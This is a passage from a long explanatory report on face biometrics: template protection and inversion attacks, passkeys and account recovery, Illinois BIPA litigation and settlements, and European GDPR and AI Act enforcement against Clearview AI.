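Reissuing a template carries a risk, because each new version made from the same reading gives a thief more information about that reading. In the most protective setting that Stragapede and colleagues tested, one protected template provides 74 equations for the 512 unknown numbers. Seven versions provide 518, more than the unknowns. In their experiments, combining stolen versions made inversion more likely to succeed. An operator can probably reduce this risk by taking a new photograph each time and deleting the old one, though the two readings will still be similar.

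### Encryption and yes-or-no answers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare templates without decrypting them, whereas standard encryption exposes each template during the comparison. *IDFace* (2025) describes a system that searches a whole gallery this way. One server holds the encrypted templates, and a separate server holds the secret key. The design protects against a thief who steals the database, but not one who also gets the key. Stragapede and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption for aid work, partly because it needs too much computing for cheap phones.

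An attacker may not need the key to recover an encrypted template. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) concluded that encryption alone can't guarantee irreversibility, because a login system's answers also reveal information. Rahimi and colleagues showed that even a plain "accept" or "reject" is enough to reconstruct the template if an attacker can make enough login attempts.

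The method is based on geometry. The match threshold draws a boundary around the victim's template, and the system accepts anything inside it. If you know three points on the edge of a circle, you can work out where its centre is. In the same way, about 500 points on the boundary reveal a template of 512 numbers. The attacker finds a template that the system accepts by chance, then uses further attempts to locate points on the boundary. For systems that use cosine similarity, the average number of attempts is:

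attempts = 1 / false match rate + P × d

Here d is the length of the template and P is the number of attempts used to locate each point. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, a template of 512 numbers and 20 attempts per point, the attack takes 1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 attempts. It reconstructed 97.6–100% of the templates almost perfectly, depending on the system. Another version needed about 2,000 attempts because it used an AI image generator to rule out templates that no real face would produce. If the system revealed similarity scores, about 50 attempts were enough.

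These attacks require unusual access, because the attacker has to send lists of numbers directly to the matching software instead of showing a face to a camera. Limits on failed attempts also help. NIST requires a system to turn off biometric login after 50 failures in a row, or 100 if it has a good liveness check. At NIST's maximum false match rate of one in 10,000, an attacker has about a 1% chance of finding an accepted template within 100 attempts. A service should also limit the total number of comparisons, because one success can reset the count of consecutive failures.

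### Cancelling a template does not cancel a face

Suppose a gym uses a strong protection method and thieves copy its database. The gym can cancel every template and issue new ones. The stolen copies will then no longer work at the gym, and they won't match the templates at a member's bank. Losing ordinary templates is worse, because a thief could turn them back into faces and try those elsewhere.

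But the member's face has not changed, so anyone who can copy it can still produce a matching reading. In the three-bit example, the system reissues the template by choosing the new key 0, encoding it as 000 and storing its difference from the first reading, which is 101. The member's later reading of 100 now becomes 001, which decodes to 0, so the system accepts it. If a photograph of the member also produces the reading 100, the system would have accepted it before the template was reissued and will still accept it afterwards, unless a liveness check rejects it.

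Reissuing the gym's templates doesn't make its members harder to find through face search either, because PimEyes and Clearview AI compute their own templates from photographs they find online.

NIST writes that template protection provides "a method for revoking biometric characteristics". This is misleading, because the operator revokes a template, not the characteristic itself. A leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but a picture of someone's face is as useful to an attacker after a service reissues the template as it was before.

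Template protection also doesn't stop an operator from searching its own gallery. Stragapede and colleagues ran such searches by transforming the probe with each registered person's secret numbers in turn. The protected system ranked the right person first in 93.7–97.4% of searches, compared with 98.1% without protection.

Sometimes such a search is the purpose of the system. Aid agencies want to know whether someone has registered twice to collect extra supplies, which unlinkable templates hide. In October 2026, Krivokuća Hahn and her colleagues showed in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* that an agency could use one carefully chosen set of secret numbers for everyone and still produce templates that resist inversion. The agency could then compare the protected templates with each other, but anyone who obtained the database and the secret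 numbers could also search the database with a photograph.

This matters most where being in a database is dangerous. Stragapede and colleagues cite the biometric devices that the US Army left in Afghanistan, which the Taliban used to find out who had worked with the Americans. Protected templates would make it harder to reconstruct faces from such a device. But aid workers often need devices that can identify people offline, and anyone who captures one and gets past its lock can point it at someone and check for a match.

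For faces, template protection mainly defends against thieves who want to reconstruct templates or link databases. It is more useful for fingerprints, because clear pictures of people's fingertips are much rarer online than pictures of their faces, so a stolen database may be the only practical source of most people's prints.

### Keys held on a device

Passkeys avoid the problem of storing faces on a server. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password:

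1. When the user registers, their phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the website.
2. At each login, the website sends the phone a new random number.
3. The phone compares the user's face with a template stored on the phone.
4. If the face matches, the phone uses the private key to sign the number, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

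The website never receives the face or a template of it. If thieves steal its database, they get public keys, which can check signatures but not create them. A recorded login can't be reused, because each login requires a signature on a different number.

If the phone goes missing, the website can delete its public key from the account so that the phone can no longer log in. The owner then registers a new phone, which creates a new key pair and unlocks with the same face. Replacing the keys is much closer to changing a password than reissuing a template is.

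NIST's 2025 guidelines follow the same reasoning. They allow biometrics only together with a physical device, require a liveness check for face recognition, and ban voice comparison. They also add advice on passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full Digital Identity Guidelines update since 2017*.

The guidelines also require services to offer an alternative to biometrics. This helps people whose faces or fingers the sensor can't read reliably, but it also gives a thief another way to get access. On a phone the alternative is usually a PIN, and a thief who watches the owner type it and then takes the phone can unlock it without the owner's face.

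Many passkeys sync between a user's devices through an online account. This makes it easier to replace a broken phone, but someone who takes over the online account may be able to copy the keys. For its highest level of security, NIST accepts only keys that can't leave the device.

### Lost phones and new accounts

A device-held key protects an account only while the owner has the device. When someone loses their only phone, the service needs another way to decide who they are. NIST allows several methods:

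- a recovery code that the user saved earlier
- a code sent to the user's address, phone or email
- a code sent to a trusted friend or relative
- a repeat of the original identity check

For an ordinary account with two-factor login, the user must provide two codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and use another login method that still works, or repeat the identity check.

An account is only as secure as the easiest way to replace its key. If the service replaces a lost key by repeating the identity check with a selfie, the face becomes the main credential again. An impostor who can pass the check can claim to have lost the phone, register their own and receive a valid key.

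This kind of recovery can also bring back the central database that passkeys were meant to avoid. NIST lets a service shorten the repeat check if it has kept a biometric sample or a good copy of the user's identity documents. For the most strictly verified accounts, the service must compare a new biometric sample with the data collected when the user first registered in person. This comparison is safer in front of trained staff than on the applicant's own phone, but the service still has to store the biometric for years.

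NIST requires services to notify users of every account recovery, which gives the real owner a chance to object. It also recommends that services encourage users to register at least two ways to log in. Someone with a spare security key can replace a lost phone without showing their face.

Opening a new account remotely is harder to protect, because the user has no passkey yet. A bank may ask the applicant for a selfie and a photograph of an identity card, then compare the two. If an impostor passes with a copy of someone else's face and card, the bank will link the new account to the impostor's phone. The passkey then protects the impostor's access to an account in the victim's name.

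Cancelling that key helps only after someone discovers the fraud, and the victim may not know that the account exists. It also does not stop the impostor from trying the same face at another bank. To prevent this kind of fraud, a bank needs evidence that does not depend on the applicant's appearance. It could ask the applicant to visit a branch, or to use an identity card with a chip that signs a random number, as a passkey does. A stolen card could still pass the chip check, so the bank would also need a PIN or a reliable face check to link the card to its owner.

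## The Illinois consent law

Passkeys and template protection limit the damage when thieves steal a company's database, but they don't let people decide whether the company collects their biometrics. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their fingerprint or scanning their face, and it lets people sue companies that break the rule.

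The legislature's main concern was that people cannot replace their biometrics. In the Act's findings, it contrasted biometrics with Social Security numbers, which some victims of identity theft can replace, and concluded that someone whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse".

### What companies must do

The Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers information based on one of these, such as a fingerprint template, if a company uses it to identify someone. It excludes photographs, written signatures, physical descriptions such as height or eye colour, and data from patients in health care.

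Before collecting a biometric, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. The person must then sign a release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a deletion policy. It must destroy the biometric when the original purpose no longer requires it, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

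A company may share a biometric with the person's consent, to complete a payment the person requested, or when a law or warrant requires it. It may not sell, lease or otherwise profit from a biometric, even if the person agrees.

Someone who wins a lawsuit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The company may also have to pay the winner's legal fees, and a court can order it to change its practices.

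The Act exempts banks covered by a federal privacy law. It also exempts state and local government agencies, and contractors while they work for those agencies, so it does little to limit police searches.

### The dispute over photographs

Companies that compute face templates from photographs have argued that the Act does not apply to them. Clearview AI made this argument when the ACLU sued it in 2020, according to the entry *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* in DAIL, a database of AI lawsuits. The Act's wording gives the argument some support, because the Act excludes photographs and its definition of biometric information leaves out anything derived from an excluded item.

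A scan of face geometry is itself an identifier, and the definition does not require the person to be present for the scan. Face recognition normally starts with a picture, so Clearview's reading would leave very little for the words "face geometry" to cover. Under that reading, a shop could photograph customers at the door and compute their templates without asking.

Courts have generally let such claims proceed. In August 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the ACLU's case, as Willkie's *BIPA claims based on photographs survives motion to dismiss* (2021) reported. Six months later, federal judge Sharon Johnson Coleman found that the biometric identifiers Clearview derives from public photographs are not themselves public, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action* (2022). On this reading, copying a portrait does not violate the Act,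 but a private company needs consent to turn it into a face template.

### Rosenbach and the Facebook settlement

Companies also argued that people who had lost nothing could not sue. Six Flags, a theme park operator, had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, according to Proskauer's *Finding Article III Standing, Ninth Circuit Declines to Do an About Face* (2019).

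Without this ruling, the right to sue would have been much less useful. A template on a company's server does a person no harm until someone misuses it, and the victim may then be unable to prove which company it came from.

Federal courts separately require plaintiffs to show a real injury. In *Patel v. Facebook* (Ikuta, 2019), a federal appeals court held that creating a face template without consent harms concrete privacy interests, which allowed a class action against Facebook to continue. The case concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised faces in uploaded photographs and suggested whom to tag.

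Facebook first agreed to pay $550 million to settle *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*. Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California rejected that deal, partly because it steeply discounted the Act's damages and did not seem to require meaningful changes. In 2021, he approved a $650 million settlement. About 1.57 million people, or 22% of the estimated 6.9 million eligible, claimed a share, and each claimant was due at least $345.

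Full damages would have been $6.9 billion at $1,000 for each of the 6.9 million people, or $34.5 billion at $5,000 each. The settlement was about 9% of the lower figure. Donato still thought it was a good result, because a jury might have accepted Facebook's argument about photographs or found that the company had acted in good faith. He also warned that a verdict of several billion dollars might be unconstitutionally large.

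Facebook also had to turn face recognition off by default and delete the class members' templates unless they gave express consent. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates.

When Meta decided to delete its face templates, Pesenti, a vice president, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules, and did not mention Illinois. The settlement does not seem to have required Meta to delete all the templates, because they belonged to people who had opted in. But Meta had just paid $650 million to settle claims from users in Illinois alone, and this probably contributed to the decision. Meta later returned to facial recognition, putting the unreleased NameTag system in the app for its smart glasses.

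### Counting scans or people

Many lawsuits under the Act are about fingerprint scanners at work. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required Latrina Cothron, a manager, to scan her finger to use its computer system. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle had estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion and warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

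The legislature changed the rule in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric from the same person by the same method, it now commits one violation, and the person can recover damages for it once. The same applies to sharing the biometric repeatedly with the same recipient.

Suppose an employer has 100 workers who each scan a finger at the start and end of every shift, 250 days a year. Together they make 100 × 2 × 250 = 50,000 scans a year.

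| Method of counting | Violations | Damages if negligent | Damages if reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million |
| Per person | 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The amendment cuts this employer's potential liability by a factor of 500. If the employer also sent the fingerprints to a payroll company without consent, the workers could probably claim for that separately, which would double the figures in the second row.

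On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* that the new limit also applies to cases that were pending when it became law. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not what companies must do, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, so the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree.

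Counting damages per person instead of per scan gives much less protection to a company with millions of users. In June 2026 a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app proceed (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against class certification. In *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, Young (2026) put the company's maximum exposure at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

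In July, the Seventh Circuit revived a lawsuit over an eyewear company's "virtual try-on" tool, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The lower court had dismissed the suit under the law's health care exemption, but the appeals court wanted more evidence on whether the exemption applied.

### Texas leaves enforcement to the state

Texas passed a similar law in 2009. It requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric for a commercial purpose. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

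The state brought its first case under the law in February 2022, against Meta, over the same kind of photo tagging as in the Illinois case. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois, even though the state's law does not allow private lawsuits.

The money went to the state of Texas, not to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned. Texans also waited 13 years for an attorney general to use the law, while Facebook users in Illinois were able to sue in 2015 without any official's help. But the Illinois approach also encouraged lawsuits over workplace fingerprint scanners in which the possible damages were far greater than any harm to the workers.

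### Clearview's settlement with the ACLU

Clearview settled the ACLU's lawsuit in May 2022 without admitting liability. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars the company from giving private businesses and individuals access to its face database anywhere in the United States. The ban does not apply to customers the Act exempts, such as banks, or to access that complies with the Act's consent rules.

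For five years, until May 2027, Clearview also may not serve police, other state or local agencies, or private businesses in Illinois. The order does not affect its work for federal agencies or for police in other states.

Clearview had to delete its old face templates but could recompute them under an exemption or in compliance with the Act, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022). The settlement therefore restricted who could search the gallery but did not shut it down.

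Illinois residents can have Clearview block them from its search results, including those the police see, but they have to upload a photograph first. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* adds that Clearview agreed to keep trying for five years to filter out photographs taken in or uploaded from Illinois. The filter probably misses most of them, since few of Clearview's pictures include the camera's location.

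### A settlement paid in shares of Clearview

A separate class action combined lawsuits from several states. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 it agreed to give the class what amounted to a 23% stake in the company. The lawyers valued this at about $51.75 million, based on Clearview's estimated worth in January 2024. The class would receive money if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

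Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If a million people from Illinois and a million from Ohio took part, there would be 11 million shares worth about $4.70 each before legal fees, and each person from Illinois would get about $47.

Many people objected that the victims would profit from the growth of the business they were suing. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two of the objectors, argued that the deal effectively required class members to endorse conduct they considered unlawful. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal because it did not restrict what Clearview did with people's biometrics. At a minimum, they wanted a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces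 Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

A district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval on 13 July 2026. Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that every class representative who supported the deal came from one of the favoured states. Nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share, so the court could not tell whether the split was fair.

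Hamilton did not object to payment in shares or to the lack of new restrictions. A trial might have bankrupted Clearview and left the class with nothing. He also considered the nationwide claim speculative, because Clearview had copied only public photographs and the claim relied on general legal principles that vary between states. People outside Illinois therefore had much less to bargain with, even though Clearview had treated their photographs the same way.

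The case has returned to the district court, and the parties do not appear to have reached a new settlement by early December 2026. A California lawsuit against Clearview is also pending. As of July 2025, the court had scheduled a jury trial for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

### The free speech defence

Clearview has argued in these cases that the First Amendment protects its search engine. If computing a face template from a public photograph is speech, then a law that requires consent for it restricts speech.

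In the ACLU's case, as EFF explained, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson agreed that computing templates deserves some First Amendment protection but rejected the strict test that Clearview wanted. She instead asked whether the Act served an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary. She decided that it did, because requiring consent gives people back control over biometrics that they cannot easily protect after a leak.

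Coleman reached a similar conclusion in the federal case, finding the Act narrow enough because people can still share their biometrics if they choose. A California appeals court rejected a related defence under a state law against lawsuits that target public debate. It ruled that selling a face database to police is not protected speech under that law, Bloomberg Law reported.

Clearview's best reply is that it cannot ask billions of people for permission, so a consent rule effectively bans face search engines. Meyerson answered that the company had created this problem itself when it "forged ahead" without checking whether its methods were legal in every state. This is a fair answer to Clearview's complaint about its business model, but it does not address the burden on other people. The Act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a journalist who computed face templates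 from online pictures to find a fugitive could also need consent.

These were early rulings on whether the lawsuits could go ahead. Clearview settled the ACLU's case before trial, so the court never made a final decision on the defence.

### Asking strangers for consent

Getting consent is practical when a company already deals with the person. Facebook could show its users a notice and a button, and an employer can give new staff a form. If someone refuses, the company can leave face recognition off or let them use a PIN.

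Consent may still not be free, because the Act allows an employer to require workers to sign the release as a condition of employment. A worker may have to choose between giving a fingerprint and losing the job. The worker at least learns from the notice what data the employer is collecting and when the employer has to delete it.

A company using a scraped photograph usually has no relationship with the person in it and may not know who they are. To ask for consent, it would first have to identify them, perhaps by running the face search that requires consent. Someone wearing camera glasses on a busy street has a similar problem with passers-by.

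Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued Facebook over photographs of him that friends had uploaded. Judge Donato ruled against him in 2022, reasoning that the legislature could not have expected Facebook to get consent from total strangers. An appeals court disagreed in 2024, holding that the Act can protect people who are not customers. Zellmer still lost because the court found that the numbers Facebook briefly computed from non-users' faces could not identify them.

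The Act effectively bans a company from computing templates of people in scraped photographs if it cannot ask them for consent. How well the ban works depends on who has to obey it and whether anyone can enforce it. The threat of damages helped push Clearview out of the private market but has had less effect on PimEyes, which still returned pictures of Illinois residents in the Cook County test.

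Since January 2026, Texas law has specified that a company cannot infer a person's consent just because their picture is online, unless that person made the picture public. This should help people whose friends post photographs of them, but it may not protect those who post their own. The EU has avoided the question of consent altogether by banning the untargeted scraping of faces.

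## European law against scraping faces

European regulators had been acting against Clearview AI for four years before the EU's ban on untargeted scraping took effect in 2025. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. Unlike the Illinois law, the GDPR covers ordinary photographs as well as face templates and lets regulators fine companies directly.

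### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can uniquely identify the person. A newspaper that keeps a portrait in its archive therefore holds personal data, while a company that computes a face template from the same portrait also holds biometric data.

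A face template processed to identify people belongs to a special category of data that also includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. In *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main British ruling on face search, the Upper Tribunal quotes an earlier finding that Clearview's templates fall into this category.

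### Why "publicly available" is not enough

A company that computes templates from scraped photographs needs both a general legal basis and an exception for special category data. The GDPR lists six legal bases, and public availability is not one of them. Clearview has no contract with the people in its gallery and never asked for their consent. Its most plausible basis is "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people affected.

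Public availability can count in the company's favour here, but it is not enough on its own. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, rejected this basis in 2021 because people who post photos do not reasonably expect a company to add them to a face search engine for police.

The exception for special data that comes closest to applying covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". Someone who posts a selfie has published a photograph but not a face template, and people who appear in a friend's photograph may not have published anything.

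Clearview's best counterargument is that the law should treat it like an ordinary search engine, since it also indexes what others have published. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled in *GC and Others v CNIL* that a search engine has to check a page for sensitive information only when someone asks it to remove a link to that page. But a search engine links to sensitive information that someone else wrote, whereas Clearview creates the sensitive data itself when it computes a template.

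Even with a legal basis, a company must tell people that it has their data, give them a copy on request and consider their objections. In 2022 the UK's regulator, the ICO, concluded that Clearview had broken all of these rules. It also found that the company had no legal basis for its processing and had never formally assessed the risks to the public.

### Fines and deletion orders by country

Privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in May 2021, and several regulators then fined the company, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview a test of the ICO's reach* (2025) explains. Hamburg's regulator had already acted on a complaint about Clearview by Matthias Marx, who later complained about PimEyes too.

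| Country | Date | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | January 2021 | None | Delete Marx's template |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
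| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU |
| Netherlands | September 2024 (announced) | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The four EU fines add up to €90.5 million. The French regulator, the CNIL, also gave Clearview two months to obey its order and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In 2023 it found that the company had not shown that it complied, and demanded another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the penalty.

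Clearview has not treated these decisions as binding. In 2024 its chief lawyer called the Dutch fine unlawful and unenforceable, because the company had no office or customers in the EU. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities and appealed only in Britain.

### The British fine and the appeals

In November 2021 the ICO announced that it planned to fine Clearview just over £17 million. The final penalty in May 2022 was £7,552,800. Clearview appealed, and under UK law it does not have to pay the fine or obey the deletion order until the appeals are over.

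The First-tier Tribunal annulled the fine and the order in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, which would normally bring a foreign company under the GDPR. But it decided that the GDPR did not apply, because all of Clearview's clients did law enforcement or national security work for foreign governments.

On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this decision and ruled that the ICO had the power to act. On 19 December the tribunal granted Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

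The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) described the arguments from a document filed by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case. The court does not appear to have published a judgment by early December.

All these hearings have been about whether the ICO had the power to act. If Clearview loses, the case will return to the First-tier Tribunal, which will still have to decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was fair.

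### Does a face search engine monitor people?

The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe, as far as that behaviour takes place there. The UK version uses the same test for people in the UK. Neither defines "monitoring" or "behaviour".

The First-tier Tribunal reasoned that a description of someone's behaviour contains a verb, so driving a car, drinking or meeting a friend is behaviour, but a person's name or height is not. It decided that merely identifying someone was not monitoring, but that police did monitor people when they used Clearview's results to learn where someone was or what they had been doing.

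The tribunal considered that Clearview itself did not monitor anyone, because computing templates and sorting them by similarity is automated mathematics that reveals nothing about behaviour. Clearview agrees. Its barrister, Anya Proops, argued that monitoring requires someone to watch or analyse people. She said that no one at Clearview can see the data and that the company does not sort pictures by what people are doing.

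The ICO's lawyers replied that a hotel with a security camera running in its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it records them in case someone needs the footage. The Upper Tribunal accepted this comparison. It also rejected the argument about sorting, because anyone who wants to monitor people would organise the information by person, not by activity.

The judges pointed to the material Clearview held about one man. Some pictures showed him with a child and a possible partner, performing music, smoking, holding a large amount of cash and carrying a handgun. Others were police portraits, and some accompanying text placed him in Memphis. Clearview had collected and sorted this material before any client searched for him. It also marketed the service as a way to learn about people, not just identify them.

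The comparison with a hotel camera is imperfect because the camera creates a new record of what guests do, while Clearview copies pictures that are already online. Web archives also keep years of material about the same people. The judges accepted that merely gathering such material would probably not be monitoring. Their conclusion therefore depends on Clearview's sorting and on its purpose of letting clients investigate people.

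They also described the gallery as a filing system organised by person, which slightly overstates what the software does. It gathers one person's pictures only when someone searches for that face. The distinction probably makes little practical difference, since the search takes seconds, but it gives some support to Clearview's claim that the client does the monitoring.

### Serving those who monitor

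The Upper Tribunal ruled that a company's processing can be related to monitoring by someone else, so the ICO can win even if Clearview does not monitor anyone itself. Clearview's clients could not investigate people in this way without its gallery, and Clearview builds the gallery only for that purpose.

Clearview argued that the law should apply only to whoever does the monitoring, because a supplier cannot know what each client does with the results. That argument would be reasonable from a company that sells general-purpose software, but it is less convincing from Clearview, which advertises its service to investigators. Proops conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the judges gave the words "related to" their ordinary meaning.

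She asked for a narrower reading because countries normally avoid regulating what happens abroad. The judges replied that the legislators had deliberately written this part of the GDPR to reach foreign companies.

Clearview also said that its foreign clients would rarely receive pictures of people in Britain. The First-tier Tribunal had accepted that such results were less likely, but it found that the gallery inevitably contained UK residents. A search compares their templates with the probe even if none of their pictures appear in the results. The Upper Tribunal decided that the small number of British results could affect the size of a penalty, but not whether the law applied.

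### Do foreign police clients put Clearview beyond the law?

Everyone in the case agrees that British and EU regulators cannot regulate foreign governments. Clearview argues that regulating the company would also regulate those governments through the "back door", because an order to delete data would change a tool that foreign police use. It considers its own processing inseparable from that of its clients.

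The Upper Tribunal answered that Clearview is a private company selling a commercial service. A company can sometimes share a state's legal immunity if it acts as the state's agent, but Clearview did not claim to be an agent. It had stressed its independence from its clients when arguing that it was not responsible for their monitoring.

A deletion order could still make Clearview's service less useful to American police. But many rules that affect government suppliers can have a similar effect, and Clearview accepted that foreign states could do their work without its service. If Clearview's argument succeeded, a company could collect sensitive data on millions of Europeans and avoid the GDPR by selling it only to foreign security agencies.

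Rijo reported that, according to Privacy International's document, this argument matters only if the Court of Appeal finds that Clearview does not monitor people itself. If the court finds that it does, the company loses the appeal.

### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Companies may not sell or supply a system for this purpose in the EU, and nobody may use one there. The ban is separate from the Act's limits on live facial recognition by police.

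Under the GDPR, a regulator has to examine a company's legal basis and weigh competing interests. Under the AI Act, a regulator doesn't need to do this for untargeted scraping, because a company cannot justify the scraping by showing that it serves a useful purpose or that the pictures are public.

Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidance on the ban, a program that copies as many faces as it can find is untargeted. The ban does not cover a program that collects pictures only of specific people, or of a group defined in advance, because that is targeted. Police could therefore collect online pictures of a particular suspect, but would still have to follow data protection law. The boundary is less clear for large groups, such as everyone who attended a demonstration.

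The guidance also leaves out several other activities:

- scraping voices or other biometrics instead of faces
- scraping without any AI system
- collecting faces to train a program that generates pictures of imaginary people
- keeping a database built before the ban, as long as nobody expands it through untargeted scraping

The AI Act therefore does not require companies to delete old galleries. Regulators still have to use the GDPR for that.

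The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A small face search company with revenue of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000. The GDPR has no such rule, so its maximum for the same company is €20 million.

The ban also probably does not cover Clearview's current business. The AI Act applies mainly to systems supplied in the EU or whose results are used there, and Clearview builds its gallery in the United States and says it has no EU customers. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not extend to companies abroad simply because they monitor people in Europe. The ban should still keep Clearview from selling its service to European police, and it applies more clearly to PimEyes, which sells subscriptions in Germany.

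Enforcement has started slowly. As the PimEyes case showed, Germany took more than a year to appoint an agency to enforce the ban.

### Why the pictures are still in the gallery

Regulators can collect a fine from Meta or Google because those companies have offices, bank accounts and customers in Europe. Clearview has none of these in the EU, as far as is publicly known, so European authorities have little to seize.

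A European regulator could ask an American court to enforce its decision, but US courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Many US states have adopted a model law that makes it easier to collect on foreign court judgments, but that law excludes fines. A regulator can therefore win its case and still have no practical way to make Clearview pay or delete anything.

Clearview also says that it cannot tell which faces to delete. After the French fine, Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, said that nobody could determine from a photograph alone whether a person was a French citizen. That is true, but the GDPR protects people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality. Whether someone is in the EU is at least as hard to determine from a photograph.

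Location data would not help much. Only about 2% of Clearview's pictures included it in 2022, so someone with 50 pictures in the gallery would have about one with a recorded location. If Clearview deleted that picture, a search could still find the other 49.

Clearview could use other clues to identify more pictures. After its settlement in Illinois, it stopped computing templates from pictures on servers with Illinois IP addresses, and from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. It could treat French websites similarly. The filter would miss pictures of French people on American websites and wrongly remove some pictures of American tourists in Paris, but it would still remove many pictures of French people.

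The difficulty of separating protected people from everyone else makes complete deletion unlikely, but it is a poor reason to delete nothing. A company that can't separate them could also stop scraping altogether, which is why the dispute matters so much to Clearview. It told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business, Burt reported.

Deletion also has to be continuous. If a picture remains online, Clearview's programs may copy it again the next day.

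### Criminal complaints and other remedies

Some regulators and campaigners want to hold Clearview's managers personally responsible. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, it said it was investigating whether it could also fine the company's directors. It argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the power to stop it but do not.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets each EU country add criminal penalties, and Austrian law allows up to a year in prison for some deliberate misuse of personal data. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which is harder than showing that a company broke a rule.

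A prosecution could pressure managers in a way that an unpaid fine does not, because they might be arrested when they travel to Europe. But the United States is unlikely to extradite them for conduct that is not a serious crime under US law, and a conviction would not by itself get any pictures deleted.

Authorities can also act against organisations in their jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. Such penalties can help keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not stop American police from searching for Europeans' faces.

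If the outside company that stores Clearview's pictures does business in Europe, a regulator could also try to make it stop storing them. This would be an aggressive use of European law, because the company may not know which pictures are unlawful and the data may be in the United States.

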